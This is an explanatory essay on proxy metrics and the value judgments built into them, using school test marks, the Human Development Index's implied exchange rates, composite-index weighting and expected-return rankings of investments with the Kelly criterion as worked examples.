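# Proxy metrics and the value judgments hidden in them

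## Targets, proxies and rankings

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity used in place of something people care about but cannot easily measure. Test marks stand in for education, step counts for health, and gross domestic product for a country's welfare. Much of the appeal of such a number is that, once every option has one, ranking them takes no further thought. But the ranking still depends on what went into the number and how heavily each part counts. Those are judgments about what matters, whether or not anyone made them on purpose.

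Suppose a school district wants to know which of its schools gives the best education. Education is the *target*, what the decision-maker cares about. It has several *dimensions*, or ways in which one school can be better or worse than another: how well pupils read and calculate, whether they attend, how they treat each other, and whether they are curious when they leave. The district has no way to measure curiosity, so it sets a test in reading and mathematics and uses the marks as a *proxy*, a measure that stands in for the whole target. If the district then ranks its schools by average mark, that average is the *score*, the single number that determines the order. Attendance, conduct and curiosity matter to the target but don't affect the score, so they are *omitted dimensions*. The proxy and the score are the same number here, but they differ when a score combines several proxies, such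 as marks and attendance.

The word "target" may suggest something more definite than most people mean by education. Fernández-Dols (2024), a psychologist, argues that such goals have too many meanings for any concrete measure to translate them, and that it is therefore a mistake to call a proxy a success or a failure. This is a fair objection to claims about exactly how far a test falls short, but it has less force against ordinary comparisons. Two parents who could never agree on a definition of education may still agree that a school got worse when a third of its pupils stopped coming, and so see that a rising test average misled them. A measure can also be useful without being perfect. Campbell (2011), in a paper first published in 1976, credited his fellow psychologists with recognising degrees of validity between worthlessness and perfection, and with being willing to use measures they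 knew were partly biased, as long as they used them critically.

### Why anyone uses a proxy

Measuring education directly rarely works, even if education is what the district cares about. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons, two of which are that the target is hard to observe and that much of its value lies in the future. Nobody can observe a pupil's understanding directly, and even a perfect measure of understanding across the district would not show officials which teacher was responsible for it. A complete measure of education would also have to reflect what today's lessons will do for pupils decades from now, in circumstances nobody can foresee.

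The remaining reason is that the district has to choose which school to expand and which to inspect. It wants its decisions to be consistent, so that if it ranks school A above B and B above C, it also ranks A above C. Anyone who can rank options in this way can also give them scores that match the ranking. A committee that ranks schools by discussion alone therefore acts as though it had a score, and an observer could try to work out that score from its choices. John and colleagues add that some goals, especially those of whole societies, do not fit a single consistent order.

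In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth compares the resources needed to find out and pursue what really matters with the value lost by pursuing a proxy instead. Spending those resources makes sense only if they are worth no more than the value lost. A test that uses few resources and loses little value is then the sensible choice, but it is hard to know how much value it loses.

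*The seductiveness of single-metric decisions*, a Surfing Complexity blog post that takes its examples from software projects, explains that a single score saves effort at the final step, which becomes a comparison of two numbers. Someone first has to map very different considerations onto one scale, which takes subjective judgment and discards information. A reader who sees only the finished list of schools can't tell where this happened.

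### Three kinds of proxy

Neth distinguishes three ways in which a proxy can differ from its target:

- It includes only some of the dimensions. A district rates schools on reading and mathematics, though it also cares about attendance and conduct.
- It includes all of them with the wrong weights, a weight being the factor that multiplies a dimension in the score. A district adds marks, attendance and conduct in equal parts because nobody knows how much more one matters than another.
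- It measures something outside the target that merely tends to go with it. A district rates schools by how many families apply to them.

Suppose the target is αx + βy, where x is learning, y is attendance, and α and β are their weights. A proxy that leaves out attendance is x alone. A proxy with the wrong weights might be x + y. A merely correlated proxy is some other quantity z, such as the number of applications. Leaving out attendance is much like giving it a bad weight, because it ranks schools in the same order as setting β to zero. People can therefore treat attendance as worth nothing by leaving out a column, even if they would never defend that as a principle.

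Neth mainly analyses proxies that include only some dimensions, on the ground that limits of measurement make them common. Real measures often both leave out dimensions and are merely correlated with the ones they include. An average test mark covers only reading and mathematics, so it leaves out other dimensions. It is also only a sign of the ability to read, though normally a good one, so it is a correlated proxy even for a dimension it covers. Both weaknesses matter once somebody tries to raise the mark.

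### Ranking options and changing them

A parent new to the district can look up schools' average marks without affecting the schools, but a district that pays head teachers according to those marks gives them a reason to change the schools. The marks can mislead both the parent and the district, in different ways.

Suppose the district has three schools. To keep the arithmetic easy, assume that education consists of learning and attendance, that the marks at first reflect learning accurately, and that one percentage point of attendance is worth one mark. The figures are invented.

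| School | Average mark | Attendance (%) | Target (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 84 | 156 |
| B | 69 | 95 | 164 |
| C | 64 | 93 | 157 |

The parent who chooses by marks picks school A, the worst of the three on the target. Nobody has cheated, and every mark is accurate. The list would mislead the parent just as much if the staff of all three schools had never heard of it.

Research on real teachers has found the same pattern. In *The Effects of Teacher Quality on Adult Criminal Justice Contact*, Rose, Schellenberg and Shem-Tov (2021) linked school records for more than 1.7 million pupils and over 33,000 teachers in North Carolina to the state's arrest and court records. They estimated each teacher's effect on test marks and, separately, on an index of behaviour that combined school discipline, absences and repeated grades. Teachers who raised marks were no more likely than others to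 improve behaviour. Having a teacher one standard deviation better at raising marks made pupils more likely to attend college, but it made almost no difference to whether police arrested them from age 16 to age 21. The estimated reduction was under 0.001 percentage points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Having a teacher one standard deviation better on the behaviour index cut pupils' later contact with the justice system by two to four per cent.

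Rose and colleagues then simulated a policy of replacing the bottom five per cent of teachers. For any rule that picked those teachers by test marks alone, they found a rule that also used behaviour and did at least as well on every long-run outcome and better on at least one. A district could therefore reject marks alone as the basis for such a decision without first settling how much college matters compared with staying out of prison. But a score that includes behaviour is still incomplete, because all the short-run measures in the study together explained no more than four per cent of teachers' effects on arrests.

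*What Do Test Scores Miss?* (Jackson, 2018) similarly found only a weak correlation between teachers' effects on test scores and their effects on behaviour, and the effects on behaviour predicted larger gains in high school completion than the effects on test scores did. *What is a Good School, and Can Parents Tell?* (Beuermann, Jackson and colleagues, 2018) found that the effect of a school in Trinidad and Tobago on high-stakes tests was only weakly related to its effect on arrests, dropout, teenage motherhood or formal employment. These studies estimate the effects of teachers and schools. A published table of raw averages has a further fault, since it partly reflects which pupils enrol.

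Suppose the district now pays a bonus for the highest average mark. School C spends the spring on past papers and stops following up on absences. Its average mark rises from 64 to 73, its attendance drops from 93 to 88, and its pupils read and calculate as well as before. C now ranks first by average mark, but its score on the target falls from 157 to 152 (64 for learning, which hasn't changed, plus 88 for attendance), the lowest in the district.

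The omitted dimension got worse because effort moved away from it, and the mark stopped reflecting the learning it once measured. A score covering more dimensions would reveal only the first problem. If the district added attendance to its formula, C would score 161 and still rank above A, although A is now the better school.

John and colleagues say that this kind of pressure arises when a score has consequences for the people or things it ranks and some ways of raising it serve the target less well than others. Good teaching raises both the mark and the pupil's education. Drilling the format of the questions raises mainly the mark, while a class debate may improve education in ways that marks don't measure. A bonus on marks is meant to encourage good teaching, but it also rewards drilling, which is often easier. The damage can occur without anyone intending it, such as when a computer program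 searches for whatever scores highest. Goodhart's law is the general observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. John and colleagues stress that the pressure does not guarantee failure, because other forces in the system may counteract it.

American states have run something close to the bonus experiment by attaching consequences to results on their own tests. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* compares those results with scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a national test with low stakes. It finds considerable test score inflation, meaning that gains on the high-stakes tests outpaced gains on the low-stakes one, in several states with quite different testing systems. Education Week (2011) reported that a National Academies panel on No Child Left Behind, the federal law that held schools to account for test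 results, found that gains shrank on outside tests. They averaged about 0.08 of a standard deviation, enough to lift a pupil from the middle of the distribution to roughly the 53rd percentile. The evidence is that the high-stakes marks overstated a small improvement, not that the schools got worse.

### When an omission does no harm

Every score leaves something out, so the bare fact of an omission is a poor objection. What matters is whether the missing dimension would have changed the order. For any two schools in the table,

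difference in target = difference in marks + w × difference in attendance,

where w is the number of marks that a point of attendance is worth. The score puts the pair in the right order as long as the attendance term does not outweigh the marks and reverse the sign.

Omitting a dimension is safe when the options do not differ on it. If A had the same attendance as B, the attendance term would be zero and A would deserve its place. An omission is also safe when the options rank the same way on the omitted dimension as on the score. School B beats C on both marks and attendance, so B belongs above C whatever positive value attendance has. Schools A and B are harder to rank because A leads by 3 marks but trails by 11 points of attendance. The order by marks would still be right if a point of attendance were worth only a tenth of a mark. In such cases, whether the omission does harm depends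 on how many marks a point of attendance is worth.

Even two highly correlated dimensions can rank options differently. If both follow bell curves and their correlation is 0.9, they still put about one pair of options in seven in opposite orders. With no correlation, they do so for about half the pairs. In the North Carolina data, teachers' effects on marks were closely correlated with their effects on study skills, such as time spent on homework and reading, but had little correlation with their effects on behaviour. A ranking by marks therefore loses little by leaving out study skills, but a good deal by leaving out behaviour.

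A separate rule can also deal with the omitted dimension. If the district excludes any school with attendance below 90 per cent, A is removed, and ranking by marks alone puts B and C in the right order. This works fully only if differences above the minimum do not matter. A fourth school with a mark of 70 and attendance of exactly 90 would pass the rule and rank above B, though its total of 160 is lower than B's 164. Somebody must also enforce the rule. Schools can raise their average by pushing out weak pupils, and Education Week described a federal rule that may discourage this by requiring schools to count as a dropout any pupil who "transfers" to a school that awards no diploma. The same National Academies researchers warned that state and federal officials did too little outside monitoring to ensure that such programmes worked as intended.

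If leaving out a dimension is safe only because the options happen to be equal on it, or happen to rank the same way on it, it stays safe only while the options stay the same. Marks put B and C in the right order before the bonus but not after it, because C had changed. A minimum standard holds up better under this kind of pressure because it limits the loss, though it doesn't prevent it. With the limit at 90, school C could let attendance fall from 93 to 90, but no further without losing its place on the list. Neth makes the same point in general terms, that maximising a proxy can leave things better than at the start simply because the omitted dimension had no room to fall further.

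Maximising an incomplete score can even give the best result on the target. Neth describes dividing five units of resources between two dimensions, where the target counts the second dimension double and the score includes only the second. Moving a unit from the first dimension to the second takes one point off the target and adds two, so the division with the highest score is also the best on the target. The same would be true of a school that gave up attendance for learning, if each point of attendance it lost led to a gain in learning worth more than that point.

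## How a score sets exchange rates between dimensions

Whether marks alone ranked two schools correctly depended on w, the number of marks that a point of attendance is worth. That number is an *exchange rate*, which is how much one dimension must rise to keep the score unchanged when another falls by one unit. Economists call it the marginal rate of substitution. Any district that ranks schools by a formula has a value of w, whether it settled on that value after months of consultation, copied it from a neighbouring district or never thought about it.

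In a weighted sum, the exchange rate is a ratio of weights. Let the score be

S = a × marks + b × attendance.

Suppose a score is S = a × marks + b × attendance. If attendance falls by one point, S falls by b, and marks have to rise by b/a to restore it. With a = 2 and b = 1, half a mark makes up for a lost point of attendance. The same is true of every pair of dimensions in a longer sum, so the weights in a ten-dimension score set exchange rates for all 45 pairs.

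Scores that are not sums also have exchange rates, but the rate can differ from one option to the next. The rate between attendance and marks is the effect on the score of a small increase in attendance divided by the effect of a small increase in marks (in calculus, the ratio of the two partial derivatives). This rate holds only for small changes.

Leaving attendance out of the score sets b to zero, so the exchange rate b/a is also zero. A school would rise in the ranking if its average mark went up by a tenth and its attendance fell by half, and no improvement in attendance could make up for losing a tenth of a mark. Even officials who leave attendance out only because they can't agree on its value are giving it a value of zero, the lowest anyone could propose without counting attendance as bad. Investors who rank funds by expected return alone likewise give risk zero weight.

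The effect of a weight also depends on the scale it applies to. Suppose the district converts marks and attendance to scales from 0 to 1 and takes a plain average. If marks run from 0 to 100 and attendance from 80 to 100, one mark is a hundredth of its scale and one point of attendance is a twentieth, so a point of attendance is worth five marks. If the attendance scale starts at 0 instead, a point is worth one mark. The weights are equal in both versions, and few people would recognise that choosing where a scale starts is a decision about how much attendance matters.

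### The Human Development Index

The Human Development Index (HDI) shows how much can depend on such choices. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published it since 1990 and uses it to rank 193 countries. It is a composite index, a score that combines several measured dimensions. According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), it measures health by life expectancy at birth, education by years of schooling, and standard of living by national income per head.

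UNDP first converts each measure to a scale from 0 to 1. Our World in Data's *Human Development Index* page gives the current limits as 20 and 85 years for life expectancy, and $100 and $75,000 for income, in international dollars at 2021 prices. With L for life expectancy and y for income,

life index = (L − L_min) / (L_max − L_min)

income index = ln(y / y_min) / ln(y_max / y_min).

The logarithm means going from $1,000 to $2,000 counts as much as going from $10,000 to $20,000. The schooling index averages the years adults have completed and the years a child can expect to complete.

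Until 2010 the HDI was the ordinary average of the three indices. Since then it has been their geometric mean, the cube root of their product:

HDI = (life index × schooling index × income index)^(1/3).

UNDP made the change because an ordinary average treats the three indices as perfect substitutes. Under that average, a country with indices of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would tie with one that has 0.5 on all three. With the geometric mean, the first country scores about 0.36 and the second still scores 0.5, so the new formula penalises uneven development.

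The exchange rate between income and life expectancy follows from taking logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

ln HDI = ⅓ ln(life index) + ⅓ ln(schooling index) + ⅓ ln(income index).

A small rise in life expectancy increases this by 1 / [3(L − L_min)] per year. A small rise in income increases it by 1 / [3y ln(y / y_min)] per dollar. Dividing the effect of a year by the effect of a dollar gives

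income that offsets one year of life expectancy = y × ln(y / y_min) / (L − L_min).

Schooling and the two upper limits cancel out. The lower limits remain, and they turn out to matter a great deal.

### What a year of life is worth in the index

*Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011) calculates this exchange rate for each country in the 2010 index. In Zimbabwe, then the poorest, a year of life expectancy was worth $0.51 of annual income per head. A policy that raised annual income there by 52 cents per person and cut life expectancy by a year would have increased Zimbabwe's HDI. The next lowest figure was $5.51, in Liberia. In the richest countries, a year was worth about $9,000, more than 17,000 times as much as in Zimbabwe, although average income was only 460 times as high.

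These results are easy to reproduce with round numbers. Dividing the formula by y gives the value of a year of life as a share of income, ln(y / y_min) / (L − L_min), where L_min is 20. In a country with an income 8 per cent above the lower limit and a life expectancy of 47, the share is ln(1.08)/27, or just under 0.3 per cent. That is 50 cents on an income of $175. In a country with 500 times the minimum income and a life expectancy of 76, the share is ln(500)/56, or about 11 per cent, which is roughly $8,900 on an income of $80,000.

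The figure for the poor country is thus tiny largely because its income is close to the lower limit. If that limit were $100 and everything else stayed the same, a year of life there would be worth about $3.60 instead of 50 cents. Someone setting the limit could easily regard the choice as technical, even though this change would multiply the value of a year of life by seven.

The older formula used an ordinary average, which makes the exchange rate y × ln(y_max / y_min) / (L_max − L_min). This is the same share of income in every country, about 10.2 per cent with today's limits. The geometric mean multiplies that share by the income index and divides it by the life index, so it lowers the value of a year of life in any country that does worse on the income scale than on the life expectancy scale. This is true of most countries. Ravallion found that switching to the geometric mean reduced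 the value of longevity in all but eight of 169 countries.

Recent data give less extreme results. UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex HDI Table* (2025) puts Iceland's income at $69,117 per head and its life expectancy at 82.7 years in 2023. For India, a much poorer country, Rediff's *India Breaks Into High Human Development League For First Time* (2026) gives a 2025 HDI of 0.700, a life expectancy of 72.5 years, 13 expected years of schooling and 7.3 years completed by the average adult. Solving the HDI formula for India's income gives about $10,500, assuming UNDP has kept the same limits. The last row of the table shows an invented country closer to the bottom of the scale.

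| Country | Income per head | Life expectancy | Income that offsets a year of life | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland, 2023 | $69,117 | 82.7 | $7,200 | 10.4% |
| India, 2025 | $10,500 | 72.5 | $930 | 8.9% |
| Invented country | $1,000 | 60 | $58 | 5.8% |

A growing economy could add $58 to an income of $1,000 within a year or two. This supports Ravallion's warning that a poor country's HDI could still rise with modest growth even if its health system collapsed.

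The exchange rate for schooling has attracted less attention but is at least as odd. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, found that the new index gives extra schooling a value many times its economic return. With the Indian figures, an extra year of schooling for the average adult is worth about $2,700, a quarter of income per head. That year would also offset a loss of nearly three years of life expectancy, leaving India's HDI unchanged.

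The index also gives zero weight to income above $75,000 per head, where its income scale stops. UNDP's table gives Norway $112,710 per head, so Norway could lose a third of its income with no effect on its HDI. Iceland's income is less than $6,000 below that limit, so extra income there could make up for at most about three-quarters of a lost year of life.

Inequality within a country also has no effect on the HDI, because all its inputs are averages. UNDP publishes a separate version adjusted for inequality, which lowers India's score from 0.700 to 0.490, according to Rediff. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) also introduced a Nature Relationship Index covering 152 countries. Countries with low and very high HDIs score almost the same on it, at 0.62 and 0.61 respectively. Keeping this index separate means UNDP doesn't have to decide how much income a forest is worth, but rankings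 based on the HDI alone still give forests no weight.

### The dispute over these figures

According to Ravallion, in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, the economist Francisco Rodríguez defended the new index by arguing that the implied money values of longevity and schooling were irrelevant to the HDI, and that it was even "incorrect" to calculate them. Ravallion answered that an exchange rate is the ratio of two marginal weights, and that nobody can assess a composite index without knowing its weights. He also thought Rodríguez contradicted himself by agreeing that the old index was wrong to assume perfect substitution, because how far one dimension can substitute for another is a question about exchange rates.

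Rodríguez's claim would hold if one country in every pair led on all the dimensions, as school B did over school C, because the exchange rates would then not affect the order. In many pairs, though, neither country leads on every dimension. In UNDP's table for 2023, Costa Rica has a higher life expectancy than Kuwait (80.8 years against 80.4), more expected schooling and more completed schooling. Kuwait ranks 52nd and Costa Rica 62nd, because Kuwait's income is more than twice as high. The order of these two countries depends entirely on how much income makes up for a shorter life and less schooling, so the ranking sets an exchange rate for each, even if UNDP never meant to.

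Rodríguez had a better point when he attributed the large differences in dollars to the way the index gives each extra dollar less weight as income rises. An extra dollar raises a poor country's score more, so fewer dollars are needed there to offset a change in anything else. The old formula did this too, because it valued a year of life at a fixed share of income. It would have made a year worth 460 times as much in the richest country as in the poorest, matching the gap in income. The remaining factor of about 37 comes from the geometric mean. Ravallion's complaint is strongest against that part, and he pointed out that the weight on longevity itself had fallen substantially in poor countries.

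A deeper defence of the geometric mean holds that a year of life *should* add less to a poor country's score. The economist Sudhir Anand had criticised the method for counting an extra year of life more in a rich, educated country than in a poor one, arguing that life should have the same value everywhere. Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, replies that anyone offered an extra year would rather spend it with Italy's income and education than with Zimbabwe's. The year in Italy's conditions is better for the person who lives it, so it should add more to a measure of how well people live.

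Fleurbaey denies that this makes saving lives in Zimbabwe less urgent. He separates how well off each country is, which the HDI measures, from how much priority each country should get. A policy that gives priority to the worst off can favour a smaller gain in Zimbabwe over a larger one in Italy. The HDI would imply the opposite only if the aim were to maximise the unweighted sum of all countries' scores. He concedes that UNDP invites the confusion, because it publishes the scores without an overall assessment of how much priority the poorest countries should get.

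In *The Value of a Life-Year and the Intuition of Universality*, Fleurbaey and Ponthiere (2022) go further and argue that the strictest version of Anand's principle contradicts itself. Suppose that an extra year always adds the same value, however good or bad the year is and whatever life it extends. The value of a life then depends only on its length, so making any of its years better adds nothing, although surely a better life of the same length is worth more. They compare a year of life to a container, whose value depends on its contents. Two looser versions avoid the contradiction, but they imply that it doesn't matter how extra years are shared out among people.

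These arguments support the direction of the difference between rich and poor countries but provide little information about its size. On recent figures, the difference is quite small in HDI points, since an extra year of life expectancy adds about 0.0044 in India and 0.0052 in Iceland. But Ravallion's complaint is about exchanges within one country. One can accept that a year in Zimbabwe contains less than a year in Italy and still doubt that a Zimbabwean would give up a year of life for 52 cents a year. Fleurbaey himself says that the choice of the lower limits needs either very strong arguments or a check that the conclusions hold under other choices.

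As an alternative, Ravallion proposed an index devised by the economist Satya Chakravarty that generalises the old HDI. It also drops perfect substitution but, by Ravallion's account, has less objectionable exchange rates. In *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, Eduardo Zambrano found that the Chakravarty indices have clearly more sensible exchange rates, but the HDI produces more sensible rankings. He traced each fault to particular assumptions behind the formulas and showed how to build an index without those assumptions, using the public's views on what the exchange rates should be.

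Because of Zambrano's paradox, designers of a score can't assume that a formula with reasonable exchange rates will also produce a reasonable ranking, or the reverse. What counts as reasonable is a judgment in both cases. If every exchange rate looks right but the ranking looks wrong, designers have to give up either their intuition about the ranking or one about the rates, and the formula doesn't determine which.

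### Stated weights and actual influence

In a composite index, a dimension's effect on the ranking depends on how much its scores vary as well as on its weight. If schools barely differ in attendance, attendance may account for almost none of their ranking, even with a weight of 50 per cent. Publishers usually state the weights as percentages, and readers take these alone to show how much each dimension matters.

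*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) illustrates the problem with a university dean who rates her staff on publications, teaching, and office hours and administration. She wants all three to matter equally, so she takes a plain average. Suppose the three are unrelated, but publications have seven times the variance of the others. The squared correlation with the overall score is then 0.78 for publications, but only 0.016 for teaching and for administration. Staff differ so much in publications that differences in teaching barely affect the ranking.

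The dean can deal with unequal spread by standardising, which means dividing each measure by its standard deviation. The exchange rates then depend on which schools are on the list, because the standard deviations do. In the earlier table of three schools, standardising and weighting equally makes a point of attendance worth about 0.7 marks. If school A closes, the remaining two differ by 5 marks and 2 points of attendance. Although their results and everyone's view of attendance are unchanged, a point of attendance is now worth 2.5 marks.

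Standardising also doesn't change the correlations between measures. If the dean's three measures have equal spread, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and neither is correlated with publications, the squared correlation with the overall score is 0.66 for both teaching and administration and 0.23 for publications. Teaching and administration tend to move the score in the same direction, so together they outweigh publications. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts for nearly three times as much as research, even though the formula gives them the same weight.

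To measure influence in real indices, Paruolo and colleagues ask how much less the scores would vary, on average, if one dimension were held fixed. Take all the countries with roughly the same life expectancy and see how much their HDIs still differ. Repeat this at every level of life expectancy, average the results, and compare them with the variance across all countries. The proportional reduction is what they call the *main effect* of life expectancy:

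main effect of x = V[E(score | x)] / V(score),

where V is variance and E(score | x) is the average score of the options with a given value of x. They estimate that average with a smooth curve that can bend to fit the data. Where the relation is a straight line, the main effect equals the squared correlation, as in the dean's case. They then compare ratios of main effects with ratios of stated weights. The largest gap between the two is their measure of discrepancy, which is zero when influence matches the weights exactly.

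The 2009 HDI had a discrepancy of 0.63 between its stated weights and the influence of its measures. UNDP had given life expectancy and income a third of the weight each, adult literacy two-ninths and school enrolment one-ninth. Holding any one of the four constant would have reduced the variance in HDI scores by 78 to 84 per cent, because the measures were so closely correlated that countries ranked in much the same order on each. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic" in such cases.

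For the 2010 HDI the discrepancy was only 0.07. Its three dimensions had equal weights and nearly equal main effects, between 84 and 90 per cent. Ravallion criticised this same version for valuing a year of life in Zimbabwe at 51 cents. The dimensions of an index can thus have well-balanced influence across countries even when the exchange rates between them are very strange within one country. Paruolo and colleagues found the dimensions just as evenly matched when they recalculated the index with an ordinary average, so the geometric mean did not produce the balance.

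Paruolo and colleagues also examined two university league tables from 2008. In the Academic Ranking of World Universities, produced by Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the six measures have weights of either 10 or 20 per cent. When the main effects are rescaled to add up to 100 per cent, their shares range only from 14 to 19 per cent, so the measures differ less in influence than in weight. The discrepancy was 0.36. The table from the *Times Higher Education Supplement* (THES) did somewhat worse, at 0.42, but fitting looser or tighter curves gave overlapping ranges for the two tables, so the difference between them is uncertain. The shares for THES below are rescaled in the same way.

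| Measure in the THES table | Stated weight | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of academics | 40% | 36% |
| Opinion of employers | 10% | 24% |
| Staff per student | 20% | 9% |
| Citations per member of staff | 20% | 17% |
| International staff | 5% | 5% |
| International students | 5% | 7% |

Opinion surveys had half of the table's stated weight but about 60 per cent of the influence. Staff per student, the table's main indicator of teaching, had less than half the influence its weight suggests, so a reader who chose a university believing that teaching made up a fifth of the result would have been mistaken.

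Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that would make each measure's influence match the publisher's intentions, using squared correlations to measure influence. For the 2009 HDI, both league tables and an index of African governance, at least one weight would have to be negative, so a country or university would lose points for doing better on that measure, which no publisher could defend. They found workable weights only for the Sustainable Society Index. Its publisher had given "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world" the same weight, but holding the resources score constant would have cut the variance of the index by about two-thirds, and holding the other constant would have cut it by less than a tenth. To give them equal influence, "sustainable world" would need a weight of 0.41 and resources 0.16.

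A dimension's main effect reflects its correlation with the other dimensions as well as its weight. Suppose the dean drops administration from her formula and averages publications and teaching alone. Administration still has a correlation of 0.7 with teaching, so its main effect on the new score is about 0.25, slightly more than publications had in the original formula. But holding more office hours would no longer raise anyone's score, and holding none would not lower it. A high main effect is therefore no evidence that a score protects a dimension. The weight and the exchange rates are better evidence, because they determine how the score changes when someone gives up one thing to get more of another.

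## Ranking by expected return

A fund's *expected return* is the average of the returns it might earn, each counted in proportion to its probability. For possible returns r₁, r₂, …, rₙ with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ,

expected return = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ.

A fund with an even chance of gaining 42 per cent or losing 18 per cent in a year has an expected return of 12 per cent. The term is slightly misleading, because the fund cannot return 12 per cent in a single year.

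An investor who ranks by expected return alone must rank this fund equal to a bond that pays a guaranteed 12 per cent. Someone who has no preference between the two is *risk-neutral*, meaning indifferent between a gamble and a sure amount equal to its average payoff. Many people are not risk-neutral. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak calls it uncontroversial that many would rather have $50 than a coin flip between nothing and $100. A ranking by expected return is the one a risk-neutral investor would choose, even if its creator never thought about risk.

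### Four funds

A simple way to bring risk into the score is to subtract a penalty for it:

score = expected return − (γ/2) × variance.

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far returns typically differ from their average. The number γ is the *risk aversion parameter*, which sets how much return the investor will give up to avoid risk. The table applies the formula to four imaginary funds, with all figures in per cent.

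| Fund | Expected return (γ = 0) | Standard deviation | Score at γ = 1 | Score at γ = 2 | Score at γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 30 | 7.5 | 3.0 | −6.0 |
| B | 9 | 12 | 8.3 | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| D | 6 | 10 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

At γ = 0 the order is A, B, C, D. At γ = 2 it is B, C, D, A. Fund A drops from first to last because it has the highest variance, 0.30², or 0.09, which takes 9 percentage points off its score at γ = 2. Fund C loses less than half a point.

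Two funds tie when the difference in their expected returns equals the difference in their penalties, so the break-even value is

γ = 2 × (difference in expected return) / (difference in variance).

Funds A and B score equally when γ is 2 × 0.03 / 0.0756, or about 0.79. B and C score equally when it is 2 × 0.02 / 0.0108, or about 3.7. An investor should choose A if her γ is below 0.79, B if it is between 0.79 and 3.7, and C if it is higher. She can estimate her γ without algebra, because each score is the sure return she would accept in place of the fund. If she would swap fund A for a guaranteed 8 per cent return, her γ is above 0.79 and A is not the best fund for her.

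Funds C and D are the only pair whose order does not depend on γ. C has a higher expected return and a lower standard deviation, so it dominates D, and nobody who dislikes risk or is indifferent to it could prefer D. The formula is only one way of penalising risk. The Sharpe ratio, for example, combines return and risk differently.

### Whether luck averages out

A natural defence of ranking by expected return is that good and bad luck cancel out over many decisions, leaving a result close to the average. How well this defence works depends on the number of decisions and how their results combine.

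A charity project might have a 60% chance of doing one unit of harm, a 30% chance of having no effect and a 10% chance of doing seven units of good. Its average effect is −0.6 + 0 + 0.7 = +0.1, so a ranking by expected value puts it above doing nothing, although harm is the most likely result. A charity that ran 100 such projects, all independent, would still have about a one-in-three chance of doing net harm. It would need to run about 1,500 to bring that chance down to 5%. If the projects all relied on the same mistaken belief, running more of them wouldn't help.

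The results of these projects can at least be added together, whereas investment returns multiply, because each year's gain or loss applies to whatever is left from the year before. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, show how much this matters with a coin toss that adds 50 per cent to a stake on heads and removes 40 per cent on tails, for an expected gain of 5 per cent. A gambler who stakes a fresh dollar on every toss gains five cents a round on average, and over a long enough run she will almost certainly come out ahead. But if she stakes everything she has each time, one win and one loss, in either order, multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so she typically loses about 5 per cent a round.

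After 20 rounds, average wealth is 1.05²⁰, or 2.65 times the original stake. The median, from ten wins and ten losses, is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35 times the stake. About three-quarters of gamblers finish with less than they started with, while the other quarter hold 91 per cent of all the money. As *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) explains, a few exponentially growing fortunes raise the average while almost everyone else ends up with next to nothing. The average is therefore a poor guide for a gambler who plays alone, although it would be a good one for a large group who agreed to pool their winnings.

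### The Kelly criterion

The gambler can do better by staking only part of her wealth. The next table gives her results after 20 rounds as multiples of her starting wealth.

| Share staked each round | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.65 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.28 | 1.13 |
| 12.5% | 1.13 | 1.10 |

Ranking the rows by average puts the largest stake first. Ranking them by median puts it last, with a stake of 25 per cent on top. This is also the stake that the *Kelly criterion* recommends. John Kelly proposed in 1956 that a gambler should maximise the long-run growth rate of wealth, which is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. If f is the share staked, she chooses f to maximise

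½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f),

and setting the derivative to zero gives f = ¼.

Maximising expected wealth leads to more extreme choices. *On Kelly Betting* (2017) points out that it means staking the maximum allowed on any even-money bet with the slightest advantage. A gambler who did this with a 51 per cent chance of winning each bet would have about one chance in 700,000 of having any money left after 20 rounds. The Kelly stake on the same bet is 2 per cent of wealth.

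Kelly's rule also corresponds to setting γ = 1. For small returns, ln(1 + r) is roughly r − r²/2, so expected log growth is roughly the expected return minus half the variance, which is the fund score at that value of γ. Fund A has an expected return of 12 per cent but a long-run growth rate of about 7.5 per cent, while B grows at about 8.3 per cent. An investor who reinvests everything for long enough will almost certainly end up richer with B, although A has the higher expected return every year.

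Peters and Gell-Mann think this removes the need for any theory of attitudes to risk. On their view, a rational person maximises the growth of wealth over time, which means averaging the change in wealth if gains add, and the change in the logarithm of wealth if they multiply.

The economist Paul Samuelson disagreed that everyone should follow Kelly's strategy. According to *A resource theory of gambling* (2025), he objected that people value money differently, so no single strategy can be best for all of them. *The numeraire property and long-term growth optimality for drawdown-constrained investments* (2012) reports that the dispute became heated enough for Samuelson to write one of his attacks in words of one syllable. Harry Markowitz, an equally prominent scholar of investment, had supported Kelly's strategy in a 1959 book.

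*Growth Optimal Investment and Pricing of Derivatives* replies to Samuelson that other strategies can have higher expected utility for some investors, but that in his examples the advantage comes mainly from events whose probability shrinks towards zero over time. Investors who followed those strategies, like the gambler who stakes everything on each toss, would almost certainly end up worse off by their own standards. But ignoring a tiny chance of an enormous fortune is itself an attitude to risk, and a risk-neutral gambler would reject it.

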